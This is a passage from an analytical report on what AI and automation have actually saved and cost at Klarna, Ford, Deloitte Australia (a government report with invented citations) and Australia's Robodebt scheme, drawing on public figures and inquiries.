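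Klarna also kept using the assistant. Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). He did not make clear whether that saving was for one year or the whole period since launch. If it was the total for about 20 months, it comes to $36 million a year, slightly less than the original forecast. All these numbers come from Klarna, which went public in September 2025 and had good reason to impress investors. But its published accounts include the cost of customer service, and the cost per transaction stayed low after Klarna began hiring its own agents. That would be hard to explain if the assistant had failed, unless Klarna recorded much of the cost elsewhere.

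The popular account is better supported on quality, because the chief executive said much the same. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", but she also thought that AI was well suited to simple, repetitive questions. She did not say how many customers had complained, and her remark that Klarna had laid off experienced service staff conflicts with the company's statement that it employed none.

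Klarna says customers rate its AI assistant as highly as they rate its human agents. That comparison is weak because the assistant handles easier cases. A customer who asks whether a payment went through is easier to satisfy than one who disputes a debt, so equal scores could mean that the assistant does worse than a person would on the same questions.

The other service figures may be out of date. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82 per cent since launch and that repeat issues had dropped by 25 per cent. Both figures match the claims from the assistant's first month, when a fall from 11 minutes to 2 amounted to 82 per cent. It seems more likely that Klarna was repeating the old numbers than that the assistant's performance had hardly changed in 15 months while it took on harder questions.

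On this evidence, the assistant probably saved Klarna money, though less than the fall in cost per transaction suggests, and some of the saving came from lowering the quality of service. The assistant dates from 2024, and a company starting with a 2026 model could probably automate harder cases.

### The figures that would settle it

Klarna's announcement of its second-quarter results for 2026 gives the service bill but no measure of service quality. Four sets of figures would show how much of the saving is left once quality counts:

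- Repeat contacts within, say, 30 days, for the same kinds of question, comparing customers who dealt with the assistant and customers who dealt with a person. The 25 per cent figure has no published baseline, and a customer who gives up would look the same in it as a customer whose problem is solved.
- Complaints per thousand cases, including those that reach regulators, with the share that Klarna upheld and what it paid to put things right.
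- Customers who stopped using Klarna after contacting customer service, compared with similar customers who had no need to contact it.
- The full cost of the new human agents, including recruitment, training and supervision, and the number of cases they handle.

Lost customers are probably the largest unknown, but it is possible to estimate roughly how many would cancel the saving. Saving $40 million a year on 2.3 million chats a month works out to about $1.45 per chat. Klarna expects its transactions to bring in about $1.6 billion in 2026 after processing, credit losses and funding costs, or roughly $14 for each of its 120 million active customers. The lost income would cancel the saving if one chat in ten drove away a customer for a year, or if one in fifty drove away a customer for five years.

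The public figures show no sign of losses on that scale. Klarna had 114 million active customers in November 2025 and 122 million a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). However, Klarna counts anyone who has used it in the past 12 months as active, so a customer who leaves after a bad chat can stay in the total for up to a year. The total can also rise while customers are leaving, if enough new ones join.

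## Ford: automated quality checks and the return of veteran engineers

In June 2026 executives at Ford, the American carmaker, said the company had relied too heavily on AI and automation to prevent defects, and had been hiring experienced engineers to correct this. Defects in cars can take much longer to notice than a poor answer from Klarna, which a customer often recognises within minutes. A car's owner may not find out about a weak part for eight years, and the manufacturer may then have to replace it in hundreds of thousands of cars. There is no public figure for what Ford's automated systems saved, so outsiders can examine only the costs.

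### Checking designs and checking assembly

Ford uses automated tools to check designs and to inspect vehicles. Before a part is made, engineers write down requirements, such as the load a suspension link must bear, and a design tool checks the proposed part against them. On the assembly line, cameras photograph the vehicle and software looks for faults such as a loose hose.

A camera can show that a worker has connected a hose, but not that the hose will crack after five winters. If the design is wrong, every vehicle will have the flaw, even if it is assembled perfectly.

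The cost of a mistake grows with the number of vehicles that contain it. If Ford finds the mistake during design, it has to change a computer model and repeat some tests. Once a factory is making the part, Ford also has to alter the tooling and scrap stock. After the cars are sold, it pays dealers for parts and labour on each one. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions a 2025 recall of nearly 700,000 crossovers that Ford expected to cost $570 million, or about $800 per vehicle.

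A design flaw can also lead to costs years later. NHTSA's *Safety Recall 26S08*, a 2026 notice from the US road safety regulator, covers 411,591 Explorers that Ford built between 2017 and 2019. A link in the rear suspension can fracture, which makes the car harder to steer. Nothing suggests that AI was involved in the design. But if a cheaper automated check had approved it, Ford could have counted the saving for seven years or more before the recall.

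### What the executives said

Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters on 24 June 2026 that the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which reprints Bloomberg's report.

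Poon was talking about design work. Galhotra's remark is broader and might include factory inspection. Neither named a product, gave an error rate or said when Ford introduced the tools. The hiring began around 2023. If it was a response to the tools from the start, the earliest tools are about three years older than 2026 models.

Ford says it hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers, though Ford (2026) put the number at roughly 300 in its own announcement. These engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to catch possible part failures before a design reaches a factory. They also train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools.

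### How the story changed in the retelling

Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, says Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI and rehired them when quality fell. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, likewise says Ford laid off about 300 engineers for AI before rehiring them. Poon's account for Ford, reported by Moore (2026) in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, describes a more gradual process, in which many of the most experienced engineers retired or left before the company had built their knowledge into its AI systems. The hiring then took three years.

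Only some of the 350 engineers were returning to Ford. Despite its headline, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) explains that Ford rehired some, newly hired others and promoted the rest. Ford has not said how many belong to each group.

On this evidence, Ford should not be counted among the companies that laid people off for AI and then rehired them. It has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, according to The Next Web, but the executives' published remarks do not attribute those cuts to AI, and Poon was vague about why the engineers had left. The cuts probably account for some of the lost expertise, and managers may have expected software to make up for it.

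CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* says that 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced staff caught. Ford does not say this in its quoted statements, though it may be true, since any inspection system misses some faults. The company has kept the cameras and is adding more. One system uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator to fix a fault before the part moves down the line. Ford told Rogelberg that this system was running in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras, but gave no figure for the share of faults they catch.

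### Losing the people who could correct the tools

Poon's explanation was that AI is only as good as the information used to train it. Written requirements leave out whatever nobody thought to record. Suppose a bracket cracked fifteen years ago because road salt collected behind it, and the engineer who fixed it added a drain hole to the next version but never wrote a rule about it. A tool that checks only the written rules would approve a new bracket without the hole, but the engineer would object at the first review.

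If that engineer has retired, Ford loses both the objection and the knowledge needed to correct the automated checks. Somebody has to write the missing rule or mark the old bracket as a failure in the training data, and a younger colleague may not know that it ever failed. That colleague also has little reason to doubt a design that has passed every automated check. The first sign of trouble could then be a warranty claim, several years after the experts left.

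Cuts to veteran engineers are harder to reverse than cuts to call-centre staff. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within a month, while its staff were still there. Ford had to find engineers with decades of experience who were willing to return or to leave a supplier, and it has presumably lost some knowledge permanently. Ford would have spent less if the veterans had assessed the same designs as the tools for a year or two before retiring.

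### What defects cost Ford

Rogelberg writes that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but that figure probably includes ordinary warranty repairs too. Ford paid $4.78 billion in warranty claims in 2023, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Annual Reports* (2024), and its accounts combine ordinary repairs with recalls, as the note reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* shows.

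When Ford sells a car, it sets money aside for the repairs it expects to pay for. If cars it has already sold turn out worse than expected, it has to add more. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Warranty Week for 2023 and from edgar.tools for the later years.

| Year | Paid out | Set aside for new sales | Added for cars already sold | Reserve at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.78 | 4.74 | 2.65 | 11.50 |
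| 2024 | 5.83 | 6.29 | 2.69 | 14.03 |
| 2025 | 5.73 | 6.71 | 2.27 | 17.19 |

The fourth column shows the later cost of old defects, or at least of Ford's earlier underestimates of them. This amount fell in 2025, but Ford set aside more for new sales, so the total was just under $9 billion in both 2024 and 2025.

In June 2026 the chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were contributing to "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in lower costs. An improvement of that size is hard to find in the annual figures up to 2025, but warranty costs were $450 million lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to StatementDog's *福特汽車 (F) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Ford's earnings call. Higher costs in other quarters seem to have cancelled most of that gain. Farley may have been describing 2026, for which Ford has not yet published annual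 accounts.

Ford said on its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that it was on track to cut material and warranty costs by $1 billion in 2026. Some press reports misstated this as a forecast that those costs would total about $1 billion, but warranty payments alone were almost $6 billion in 2025. Because the target combines material and warranty costs, cheaper parts could account for much of the reduction. In October, the Morningstar analyst Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings* that Ford was doing a good job on both, but did not separate them.

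### First place after 90 days

Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by JD Power (2026), a research firm that surveys car buyers. The study counts the problems that 78,514 people who bought or leased a 2026 model had in the first 90 days, and also uses repair records from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, slightly fewer than Nissan's 156.

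That was 41 fewer than the year before, when Ford was slightly worse than the industry average. The average fell by 17, from 192 to 175, so about two-fifths of Ford's improvement matched a general trend. The count also includes minor problems, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement.

A 90-day survey cannot detect a part that fails in its eighth year. Buick was the leading mass-market brand in a separate study of three-year-old vehicles, reported in JD Power's *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026). Ford still leads the industry in recalls. By late June 2026 it had issued 51 that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, and The Next Web puts that at more than double the next manufacturer's total.

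Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, though he could not say when. He is right about the delay, since a recall of 2017 Explorers is poor evidence of how Ford designs cars now. The delay also means that a 2026 car's good score in its first three months is weak evidence of how it will hold up in 2033. A better test would compare warranty claims and recalls for cars from different years at the same age. Farley was fairly cautious about this too, telling investors that the ranking was a "first down payment" towards durability and fewer recalls.

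### How much credit the engineers deserve

Ford made other major changes while it was hiring the engineers. It put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one executive in 2023 and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also began working with suppliers earlier in the design process, and says this reduced problems at vehicle launches by 30 per cent in a year.

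Workers at Ford's engine plants now take an engine apart for inspection every day, instead of about once every three months, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. AI software picks the engine by looking for unusual production measurements, even when every part is within its limits. One teardown revealed a badly fitted clip that holds a piston pin in place, and Ford confined the problem to a few hundred vehicles.

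Checking more often could save a lot of money. If a plant makes 1,000 engines a day and a fault begins just after an inspection, a teardown the next day could limit the fault to 1,000 engines. With three months between inspections, about 60,000 engines could have it. At $800 per vehicle, the bill would be $800,000 in the first case and $48 million in the second. This optimistically assumes that the first teardown finds the fault. But little of the saving would come from design reviews, and some would come from the AI that picked the engine.

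Ford says it improved most in infotainment (the screen, audio and phone connections), where it did 11 points better than the industry average. That is nearly half of its 23-point lead across all categories in the survey. The most likely cause is Ford's work on software, which included a 40-person quality team and more than 100,000 automated tests that The Next Web describes as AI-powered. Hardware specialists probably contributed less to the infotainment result.

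The timing is another reason not to give the engineers most of the credit. A new car takes years to design, and much of the work on the 2026 models was probably complete before many of the 350 arrived. Ford moved from 15th in 2023 to 10th in 2025, and then to first in a single year. Software updates and factory checks can produce results that quickly, but design reviews mostly cannot, except for parts that Ford was already redesigning. The effect of the reviews should be easier to see in vehicles launched from 2027 onwards.

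The engineers could still save Ford more than they cost. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year with benefits, all 350 cost $70 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of what Ford paid in warranty claims in 2025. If they prevented one recall every eight years as expensive as the $570 million one, the savings would cover their pay and benefits.

By the same rough calculation, if the automated systems had let Ford do without 350 such engineers, the gross saving would have been $70 million a year. One additional recall of that size every eight years would have cancelled it. Ford has not said how much labour the systems replaced, what they cost to run, or how many of the defects in its warranty bill they missed.

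## Deloitte Australia: invented references in a government report

Unlike Ford, which pays to repair the cars it sells, a consultancy that delivers a faulty report may bear only part of the cost, because others have to find the faults and deal with the consequences. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte Australia, part of the global accounting and consulting firm, that cited books that do not exist and quoted words a judge never wrote. Deloitte had used AI to prepare the references, and it later repaid about 22 per cent of its fee.

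### The contract and the report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The firm was to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that automatically penalise jobseekers, for instance by pausing their payments. Deloitte compared the system's code with legislation and policy, and delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report dated 4 July.

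The report criticised the system for poor documentation, undetected defects and a punitive approach that made the effects of errors worse, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The welfare council ACOSS relied on the report in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, which called for scrapping the framework. Jobseekers therefore had a stake in whether the report was sound.

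The errors ranged from wrong numbers to invented law:

| What the report cited | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, in seven footnotes | Neither book exists |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | The article does not exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney, in three places | Carney's article in that issue has a different title |
| A statement by "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the *Amato* case | Justice Davies's orders contain neither the words nor those paragraphs |
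| A case number for *Amato*, in three places | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |
| Report No 3 of 2017 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman | It was Report No 2 |

*Amato* is a leading case about Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. The invented statement was about who has to prove that a debt exists, an important point in a review of an automated welfare system.

### How a language model invents a citation

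A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Citations follow a strict pattern of author, title, publisher, year and pages. The details of a famous book appear so often in the model's training text that the most likely continuation is usually correct. With an obscure work, the model may have learned the pattern and something about the author but not the title, so it produces a title that such an author might have written. Nothing in this process checks that the work exists unless the software also searches for it.

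The false Crawford titles fit this explanation. Federation Press published Crawford's book *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* in 2017. Both invented books are attributed to the same author and publisher and have "The Rule of Law" in the title, but the rest of each title is about administrative justice or discretion, which is closer to the subject of Deloitte's report.

A false citation like this looks the same as a true one, so a checker has to look up both. The false one may take slightly longer, because a search that finds nothing might have been a poor search. Department staff looked up the citations in both Deloitte documents. Their spreadsheet, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), has about 185 entries. They marked about 60 for review, often for something minor such as a missing co-author, but there were more than a dozen works they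 could not find at all.

If each entry took ten minutes, the check took about 31 hours, including 21 on references that staff judged accurate. The staff also missed some errors. They flagged the wrong Ombudsman report number in three footnotes but accepted it in two others.

### Who found the errors

The department had a chance to catch the errors before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including three footnotes with broken links. But the invented academic works had no links to check, and the timetable allowed only three days for comments, corrections and delivery.

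Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. He noticed a book attributed to Crawford that he had never heard of and that was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). An expert can spot such a mistake in seconds, but the client cannot count on an expert reading the report.

Rudge alerted the press, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review sent questions to Deloitte and the department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. That afternoon Deloitte proposed a media statement saying "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. In a letter that evening, it said the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the *Amato* quotation, and the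 department demanded a check of every reference and statement.

### What Deloitte admitted

Deloitte described two uses of AI in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance (2025), which runs the panel of approved consultants and released the letter. With the employment department's consent, Deloitte had analysed the system's code using ChatGPT-based tools that ran in that department's own cloud account. The revised report identifies the model as GPT-4o.

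The second use came at the end of the project, when staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house platform, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations". Deloitte attributed the citation errors to this use. MyAssist ran on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a 2026 model with a search tool can check whether a book exists, so the case is weak evidence about how often a current system would invent one.

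Deloitte's explanation is incomplete. The firm said staff had given the tools a complete source list along with the draft citations. But a tool that only had to format a complete list of real sources would have had no missing entries to fill with an invented book, so either the list was incomplete or some of the false works were already in the drafts.

Two references in the department's spreadsheet also end with a government web domain followed by "+2" or "+10". These endings look like the source labels in ChatGPT's search answers, so someone may have pasted in text from a chatbot that was finding sources as well as formatting them. The evidence is circumstantial, and the only uses of AI that Deloitte has described are formatting and summarising.

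In September, Deloitte said that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in a letter of 14 October (Deloitte, *Apology*, 2025) that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

### Corrections and the refund

Rishniw made three requests of Deloitte in a letter dated 8 September, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has published. She asked for corrected documents, with a statement of how Deloitte had verified the references. She also asked Deloitte to correct its letter to the Department of Finance, in which it said it had told her department what caused the errors. According to Rishniw, Deloitte had apologised but never mentioned AI. Third, she asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

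Deloitte repaid the instalment and sent new versions on 26 September. It had corrected the references, rewritten the *Amato* summary and edited the text for clarity. It had also added a disclosure of the agreed code-analysis tool, but its list of changes doesn't mention disclosing the tools that had handled the citations. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department published the new report on 3 October, then replaced it with another corrected version on 3 February 2026. The September review had apparently missed some errors too.

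### Whether the findings still stand

Deloitte and the department both maintain that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations. But Rudge told Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could not be trusted because an AI had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, called for a full refund.

Part of Rudge's argument is weak. Readers of the first version did not know about the AI analysis, but the department had approved it after assessing a proposal from Deloitte. Using AI to trace how code works also does not show that the result is wrong. The findings about software defects rest mainly on code, internal documents and interviews, so an invented law book has little bearing on them.

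The legal and policy arguments are harder to defend. The final report cited the first invented Crawford book in six footnotes, each with page numbers. Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with one chapter by three authors, without page numbers. It also proposed replacing Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one about the office of the Information Commissioner. A critic quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* said the new references suggested that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. That seems right, because an author who had relied on a real source could have named it.

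Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that confirmed the findings. Deloitte called the review independent, but a firm that wants to keep its fee and client has an obvious interest in the result. A sceptical reader would want someone outside the firm to repeat part of the code analysis, and the published letters mention no such check.

### Who gained and who paid

The public record does not show how much time AI saved Deloitte, or that Deloitte used it to cut costs. Deloitte said it wanted to improve efficiency and quality. But the final payment was for delivering a report of professional quality, so the firm would have kept the benefit of any time saved on that work.

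| Party | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Any time saved; about A$342,000 of the fee | The refund, an internal review and corrections |
| Employment department | The report and the refund | Checking about 185 references, dealing with Deloitte and answering questions in parliament |
| Department of Finance | None apparent | An investigation and letters to other agencies |
| Rudge and the academics cited | None apparent | Time spent finding or confirming errors; false works under the academics' names |
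| Jobseekers and welfare groups | None from the use of AI | Doubts about a report that supported their complaints |

A rough calculation suggests the AI saved little on the citations. Assuming five minutes per citation and A$300 an hour, formatting 185 by hand would take about 15 hours and cost about A$4,600. The refund was about 21 times that amount. The AI may have saved far more time on the code analysis, but neither party has published a figure.

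At the same rate, checking the 185 references for ten minutes each would have cost about A$9,250, twice what the formatting saved. A researcher who writes a citation with the source open does much of this checking along the way. If an AI writes the citation, someone has to check it separately, so the firm may save no time unless it skips the check.

If the refund were the only penalty, skipping the check would still save Deloitte money on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 9.5 per cent. But the actual penalty was higher. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December 2025, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article. The Department of Finance had also written to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, and was still investigating whether the firm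 had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. If it had, the employment department could ask for more money back.

### Similar reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte Canada wrote a 526-page plan for health-care staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province published in May 2025. It cited at least four works that do not exist, according to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the plan used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analysis and credited real researchers with work they had not done. According to CTV News, one fake article supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally and overseas. An error there could affect hiring decisions, so it is potentially more serious than a wrong footnote about legal theory.

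Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of research citations but not to write the report, and that it stood by its recommendations. The province also defended the plan, saying its main value was a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect. The province had paid about C$1.6 million and was still considering compensation in March 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

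A complaint to the province's accounting regulator also failed. Brake reports that the regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction because the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, not its registered accounting firm.

A client can also introduce such errors. False citations appeared in the province's ten-year education plan in 2025, but its authors said someone inside government had probably introduced them after the draft was submitted. Brake (2026) reports in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* that the education department later appeared to accept this explanation.

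### New contract rules on AI

Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte did not mention AI. The province began changing its contract templates in December 2025, ten days after the Independent, a local news outlet, revealed the false citations. Bidders must now declare how they intend to use AI, and the province can refuse or audit that use. The Canadian Press found that Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia still had no such provisions in March 2026.

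Australia has also changed its templates for hiring consultants, and agencies now state whether a supplier may use AI. Suppliers with permission can use only systems the agency approves, and must check the output and keep detailed records, according to an email released by the Department of Finance. The government also plans a clause that keeps consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, Oberon Review reported.

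These rules would have made it harder for Deloitte to use AI on the citations without telling its client. They might do less to improve checking, because Deloitte already trained its staff to compare AI output with the original sources and the errors still got through. The records should at least help a client find out what went wrong and claim its money back. A general duty to carry out quality checks does not specify how much of the output a supplier must check.

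Australia's Department of Finance also asks agencies to consider what they might lose by banning AI, warning in its *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) that a ban could make projects slower and more expensive. If that is true, a client that permits AI should expect a lower price or a better report. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University in Newfoundland, told The Canadian Press that governments should expect more thorough reports, with more interviews and clearer methods. Agencies can also negotiate lower fees, but under a fixed price, any time saved after signing benefits the supplier.

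## Robodebt: an automated welfare debt scheme in Australia

The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. A computer applied a fixed rule to tax and welfare records, without machine learning. *Amato*, which Deloitte's report later misquoted, was one of the court cases that ended the scheme. Robodebt is the only case here in which public inquiries examined both the promised savings and the costs, although it is not evidence of how well a 2026 AI model works.

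The main inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes. The government had budgeted for savings of almost A$4.8 billion. The Commission found that the scheme had instead cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their income every two weeks, but employers could give the tax office a single total for the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two, in steps that the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out:

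1. Take the person's annual income from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Find the fortnights in which this average exceeds the income the person reported.
4. Ask the person for evidence that the reported income was right.
5. If the person fails to provide it, demand repayment of part of the benefit.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Their earnings for the year total A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

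| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$0 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | A$0 | A$400 |

Someone who owes nothing would receive a demand for 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. A 10 per cent penalty could bring the total to A$5,720. Averaging also understates the person's income for the time they worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they received no benefit then.

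If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system could have spread the income over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Dates would not have been enough for a casual worker who earned A$1,500 one fortnight and A$300 the next, because an annual total doesn't show how much the worker earned each fortnight. This was an impossible task in the classification by Raji and colleagues.

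The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and designed the scheme, had evidence of the problem in 2014. In its own analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small, but averaging was still a poor way to calculate what people owed.

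### Where the saving was supposed to come from

Most of the expected saving was money to be collected from recipients, and removing staff checks allowed the Department of Human Services to pursue far more of them. The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

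For Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. They would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The proposal to Cabinet forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review, so the plan depended on handling each review cheaply.

The department made recipients do the checking. They had to find evidence of what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people into replying online.

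If someone didn't reply, the system averaged their income and could raise a debt. Many letters went to former recipients at old addresses. Other people confirmed that the annual total was correct without being warned that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

A normal budget would not include the work that recipients did. If each of the 381,000 people who later received refunds had spent five hours on letters, payslips and phone calls, the total would be about 1.9 million hours, which is more than 1,000 full-time employees work in a year.

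Some of the work came back to the department, which had to hire large numbers of short-term and agency staff because so many people needed help. Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in 2017, told the Commission that the government had been forced to abandon the idea that almost all reviews would take place online.

### A budget saving without a test

A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, before the department had run a pilot. The May budget included it in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

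The forecast counted hundreds of thousands of mismatches as debts, but a mismatch can arise without any overpayment, such as when someone works only part of the year. Staff had also already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files from each year. The Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money, so the remaining files were likely to be worth much less.

The first pilots, in May and June 2015, covered 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but according to an email in November, the brief was not going ahead. The government nevertheless added two financial years to the scheme in its 2015 mid-year budget update, and another three a year later.

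The 2016 extension was a significant part of the government's plan to balance the budget. By then, cancelling the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere or admitting to a larger deficit. A company that has announced a saving to investors faces similar pressure.

The Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department for testing. It also recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they required a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

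### What the scheme saved and cost

The figures below come from the Commission, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and, for the second settlement, Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Commission's figures for debts and refunds are slightly lower than the court's.

| Item | A$ million | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
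| Savings forecast, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | 4,772 | Money the government expected |
| Savings achieved | 406 | Estimated gain |
| Costs of setting up, running and ending the scheme | 971 | Spending |
| Net cost | 565 | Costs minus savings achieved |
| Debts withdrawn | 1,763 | Claims the government had no right to make |
| Part of those debts already collected, then refunded | 751 | Money wrongly taken |
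| First class action settlement, 2020 | 112 | Compensation |
| Second class action settlement, 2025 | 548.5 | Compensation, legal costs and administration |

The scheme achieved about 8.5 per cent of the forecast saving and cost A$2.39 for every dollar saved. The government accepted the Commission's net figure.

That calculation shouldn't count refunds as new spending, because returning the A$751 million that the government had wrongly collected put the budget back where it started, apart from interest and administration. The government never collected the remaining withdrawn debts, worth roughly A$1 billion. RNZ (2025) put repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which appears to include all the withdrawn debts, even the unpaid ones.

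A second settlement added to the cost. Lawyers for the recipients appealed against the first in 2024, arguing that further evidence showed it was unfair. In September 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced another A$475 million in compensation (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The government also agreed to pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

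That settlement brings the net cost to about A$1.1 billion, assuming the Commission's A$971 million already includes the first settlement. This seems likely because the Commission's chapter on costs covers the class action. If the figure excludes the first settlement, the net cost is about A$1.2 billion.

The Federal Court approved the second settlement in June 2026. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin payments in mid-2028 to people who chose an individual assessment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, some of the compensation will arrive 13 years after Cabinet approved the saving.

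The scheme would probably have missed its forecast even if averaging had been legal. If the courts had upheld all A$1.76 billion of the withdrawn debts and every recipient had paid, the total, including the A$406 million, would have been about A$2.2 billion, less than half the forecast. This comparison is slightly harsh because the scheme closed in June 2020, two years before the forecast period ended. But the Commission concluded that the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

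### Five years of warnings

Officials received legal and practical warnings from the beginning:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it | The proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of Human Services about the scheme's problems | The Commission found that the head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
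| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | The department paid but never received the report |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
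| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had good prospects in court | Human Services had recalculated her debt, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

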